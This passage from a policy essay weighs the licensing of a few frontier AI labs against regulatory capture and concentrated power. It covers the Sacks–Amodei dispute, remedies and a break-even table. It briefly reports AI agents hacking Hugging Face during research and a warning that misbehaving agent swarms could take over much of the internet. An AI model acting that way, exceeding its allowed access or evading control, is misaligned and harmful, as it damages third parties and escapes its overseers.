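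A regulator may also be afraid to punish a firm it can't replace. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over the Enron scandal, which left four firms able to audit the largest companies. Three years later one of those four, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, and many observers thought they feared leaving only three. An AI regulator with two licence holders would face a worse version of this problem. Both labs would know that closing one would give the other a monopoly.

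The best evidence against the capture theory is how hard technology companies have fought some rules. The AI Now Institute notes that large parts of the industry fought hard against California's SB 1047, though it would have required basic documentation and reviews only from the largest companies. If regulation simply benefited incumbents, they should have welcomed the bill. But a company can oppose one bill and still shape the one that passes. Doctorow (2025) concedes that outsiders often can't tell a captured regulator from an incompetent one.

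Doctorow objects to economists who treat regulatory capture as inevitable and conclude that governments should abolish regulation. He would rather stop companies from growing more powerful than the state. On this view, a policy that deliberately leaves only two or three enormous labs creates the conditions for capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

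### The dispute between Sacks and Amodei

The most prominent argument about capture has been between David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that was damaging start-ups.

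In Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks also praised the fact that five major American companies were competing hard at the frontier. He thought fears of one model dominating all the others were far-fetched because power was spreading.

Kahn describes how the quarrel resumed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks found the supposed remark hubristic and repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source rivals.

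Amodei replied in a long post on X on 15 August. He rejected the idea that a country must choose between letting regulators concentrate AI in a few hands and distributing it widely. Fair institutions can spread power, he argued, in the way that courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and offered these examples:

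- California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.
- SB 1047, about which Anthropic was ambivalent, also exempted smaller companies. Its threshold was lower, and Anthropic objected to that.
- The federal testing that Anthropic favours is stricter for frontier models than for those behind them.
- Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would limit only the very best models and leave the followers free to catch up.

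Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed this on the enormous amount of computing it needs. He thought open-weight models help only somewhat, because they shift power to whoever owns the most chips.

Sacks answered that any new agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that developers would wait for their models to be approved while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

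The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) had published two months earlier, would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, but the proposal would not require other companies to pay for it.

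The objection that developers would have to queue for approval applies more to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* than to its framework. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI with aircraft and wants the government to block the release of models that fail safety tests. The framework is milder. It suggests that an agency could act once it found a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, so a developer wouldn't have to wait for approval.

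Sacks has a stronger case on open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from an industry letter defending them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But under the framework, a model's risk would be judged with its safeguards in place, and anyone can strip them from a downloaded model. An open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passed. That might be right on safety grounds, but it would still remove a kind of competitor that Anthropic finds inconvenient.

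Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He argues that food safety rules probably reduce the number of restaurants somewhat, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000. The comparison makes licensing look better than it should, because losing one frontier lab in four could matter far more than losing one restaurant in ten. Still, Kahn's conclusion is sound for ordinary compliance costs, which are small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

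Sacks and Amodei both have financial interests at stake, but their motives don't settle the question. Sacks invests in technology companies. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is preparing to sell shares, and Karpf notes that it boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. More importantly, Amodei's defence doesn't support the case for fewer labs. If his proposals work as he says, followers will catch up with the slowed leaders, and *more* companies will end up near the frontier. The proposals would make AI safer through the conditions on each lab rather than by reducing the number of labs. If Sacks is right, licensing would reduce the number of labs but also bring the harms of regulatory capture.

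Sacks would rely on product liability instead. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured customer won't have to prove that the developer was careless.

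Liability can't make a company pay more than it is worth. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, could perhaps pay that. A lab worth $1 billion would go bankrupt after paying a tiny part of the damages, so liability gives the smallest developers the least reason to prevent damage on that scale.

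### Control of the strongest models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the objection about power early. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper on frontier AI regulation, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a pen-maker can guarantee it of a pen.
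2. A developer that has to make its model safe will therefore let the public use it only through a restricted service, like ChatGPT.
3. People inside the company keep the full model, which is far more powerful, and use it to build the next one faster than outsiders can.
4. If AI becomes powerful enough, these insiders could become stronger than any state. People who crave power will try to steal the models, or to get jobs at the labs or on the licensing board.

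Howard thought such a board might become the most powerful group in the world, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead. He also wanted the models to be open, so that the many people with good intentions could use them to defend everyone against the few people with bad intentions.

Much of this has already happened without licensing. Anthropic released Mythos to selected institutions while the public waited for a restricted version, and AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. So licensing would at most strengthen a trend that the cost of computing had already started.

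Two of Howard's other assumptions have held up poorly over time. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during research, and a rule about commercial uses would not have prevented that. He also assumed that defenders with open models would keep up with attackers. That may be true of hacking, but Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that attackers have a strong advantage with biological weapons.

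Still, Amodei shares Howard's main worry. He fears that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI, and he compares the danger from companies to that of the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. He wants checks both outside labs and inside them, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But the record of such bodies is not encouraging. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

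The argument about power also conflicts with an argument for fewer labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more care when its lead is wide. But a lab that far ahead is also the one best placed to dominate everyone else. A government that shut down the leader's nearest rival to reduce competitive pressure would remove the company best able to resist the leader.

Officials, like executives, could abuse this power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, apparently out of concern about hacking. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the possibility that an increasingly authoritarian government would use control over releases to influence how models describe the world.

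An official who wants something improper has to get every lab to go along quietly, which is harder when there are more labs. If each lab has a 30 per cent chance of refusing in public, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 51 per cent with two labs and 76 per cent with four. The same arithmetic makes the release of a dangerous model more likely as labs are added, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse, but it helps here because one dissenter is enough to expose an abuse.

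The White House made its request without a licensing law, so the lack of one doesn't stop officials from intervening with the labs. A careful law might even restrain them. Anthropic's framework suggests that the agency should have to go to court for most remedies, act only on listed violations and treat equally capable models alike. A vague law that let officials choose among qualified applicants would give them more power over the labs.

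### One flaw in most of the world's AI

Howard warned that concentration creates a single point of failure. An example from security software is the faulty update that CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

Having fewer labs makes the worst cases bigger, though it doesn't change the average number of people a flaw reaches. Suppose the labs have equal shares of the market and each has a 10 per cent chance of shipping a serious hidden flaw. On average, 10 per cent of users are affected whether there are two labs or four, but with two, a single flaw reaches half of all users at once rather than a quarter. Damage may grow faster than the number of people affected, because fewer working systems are left to take over. If a flaw that reaches twice as many people does four times the damage, the expected damage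 is about 70 per cent higher with two labs than with four. The difference is smaller if the labs all share the same flaw.

A smaller field would also have fewer approaches to safety. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety, and a strict licence might have stopped them. Their departure created another safety programme, but also another competitor in the race to AGI. If each lab adds its own danger, the harm from another competitor could outweigh the benefit of another safety programme.

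Labs also compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This pressure depends on researchers having other labs to choose from. Whistleblowing does too, because if there were only two frontier labs, an employee who publicly criticised one would have only the other to apply to.

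Outside researchers find it hard to make up for what is lost when there are fewer developers. Konwinski (2026) points out in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can barely get access to the best systems. That is already true with four leading labs. Closing one wouldn't make the others more open, but a licensing condition requiring them to give outside researchers access could.

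### Remedies, and which of them bring competitors back

A government could try to keep the safety benefit of a licence while reducing these losses, but some of the remedies would also raise the number of labs again.

| Remedy | Main cost it addresses | Would it bring competitors back? |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for every qualified applicant | Market power and favouritism | Yes, if they can afford to train a model |
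| Public money for compliance | Market power | Yes, mainly smaller ones |
| Fixed-term licences | Entrenchment | Only if newcomers can apply; under a cap, they replace existing labs |
| A duty to share safety findings | Lost variety | Hardly any |
| Price or access rules | High prices and unequal access | No, and low prices could put some off |
| Independent evaluators | Capture | No |

An open licence would mainly help companies that had the money to compete but lacked political favour. Public funding of compliance would help those on the edge of profitability, and it would be cheap. Paying compliance bills of $20 million a year for each of ten small developers would cost $200 million a year. But both remedies would help the companies whose absence was supposed to slow the race, so a government that expects fewer developers to slow it would lose some of that effect by adopting either one.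 A government that relies on licence conditions instead could adopt both without this loss.

Fixed-term licences would let a government replace a lab that had grown complacent or too powerful, but they would also weaken a lab's reason to protect its licence. The careful bank in the earlier example had future profits worth 90 at stake and turned down a gamble that would have gained it 9.2. If its licence had an expiry date, the bank would stay careful only while it had at least seven more years of profits to lose. A government could avoid this by renewing licences for labs with good safety records, though in practice it might then renew nearly all of them.

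Sharing safety findings would recover some of the lost variety, because each lab would learn from the others' mistakes. In Gan's model, the labs respond by racing harder, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

Price rules would slow the race only if they reduced the reward for leading relative to a lab's other profits. In Gan's model, halving the prize for coming first makes labs more willing to wait, but halving both the prize and their ordinary profits changes nothing. A price cap on only the newest model would therefore work better than a general cap, though a lab might respond by keeping its newest model to itself. Amodei proposes an access rule with a different purpose, under which anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit, should be able to use AI at least as capable as the government's.

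Evaluators help against capture only if the labs can't choose them or cut off their funding. Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator. In its framework, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, rating them on the rigour of their public reasoning and assigning the best ones to labs at random. It also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take jobs at a lab.

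Amodei also backed a body like FINRA in August, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American brokers, who must join and fund it, and a federal agency oversees its work. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one with little effect on its income. An equivalent for four labs would get perhaps a quarter of its budget from each, so it would need public money or very firm oversight.

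### An illustrative break-even

A decision-maker has to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against a higher risk of *entrenched power*, meaning control by a few companies or officials that voters and courts can't easily take back.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Risk of entrenched power |
|---|---|---|
| No licence, four labs | 10% | 5% |
| Strict conditions, four labs | 8.5% | 6% |
| Two licences, few conditions | 8% | 9% |

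Compared with no licensing, issuing only two licences lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the risk of entrenched power by 4 points. It is therefore worthwhile only if entrenched power is less than half as bad as a catastrophe. If unlicensed foreign labs cancelled half the safety gain, entrenched power would have to be less than a quarter as bad.

The single number *w* covers very different outcomes, because entrenched power could mean a permanent tyranny or an expensive duopoly that Congress breaks up after ten years. Suppose a quarter of the added risk is of tyranny, with a *w* of 0.8, and the rest is of a temporary duopoly, with a *w* of 0.05. The average *w* is then about 0.24, and two licences would be better than no licensing as long as foreign labs cancelled less than about half of the gain.

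Another alternative to two licences is to impose strict conditions on all four labs. Compared with that, two licences lower the risk of catastrophe by only half a percentage point and raise the risk of entrenched power by 3 percentage points. They are worthwhile only if *w* is below one sixth, or about 0.17, so strict conditions are better if *w* is 0.24.

This result depends on whether the regulator can enforce the conditions. Suppose the labs evade most of them, and the policy lowers the risk of catastrophe only to 9.5 per cent. Two licences then reduce it by a further 1.5 points, the break-even *w* rises to 0.5, and having fewer labs becomes the better choice.
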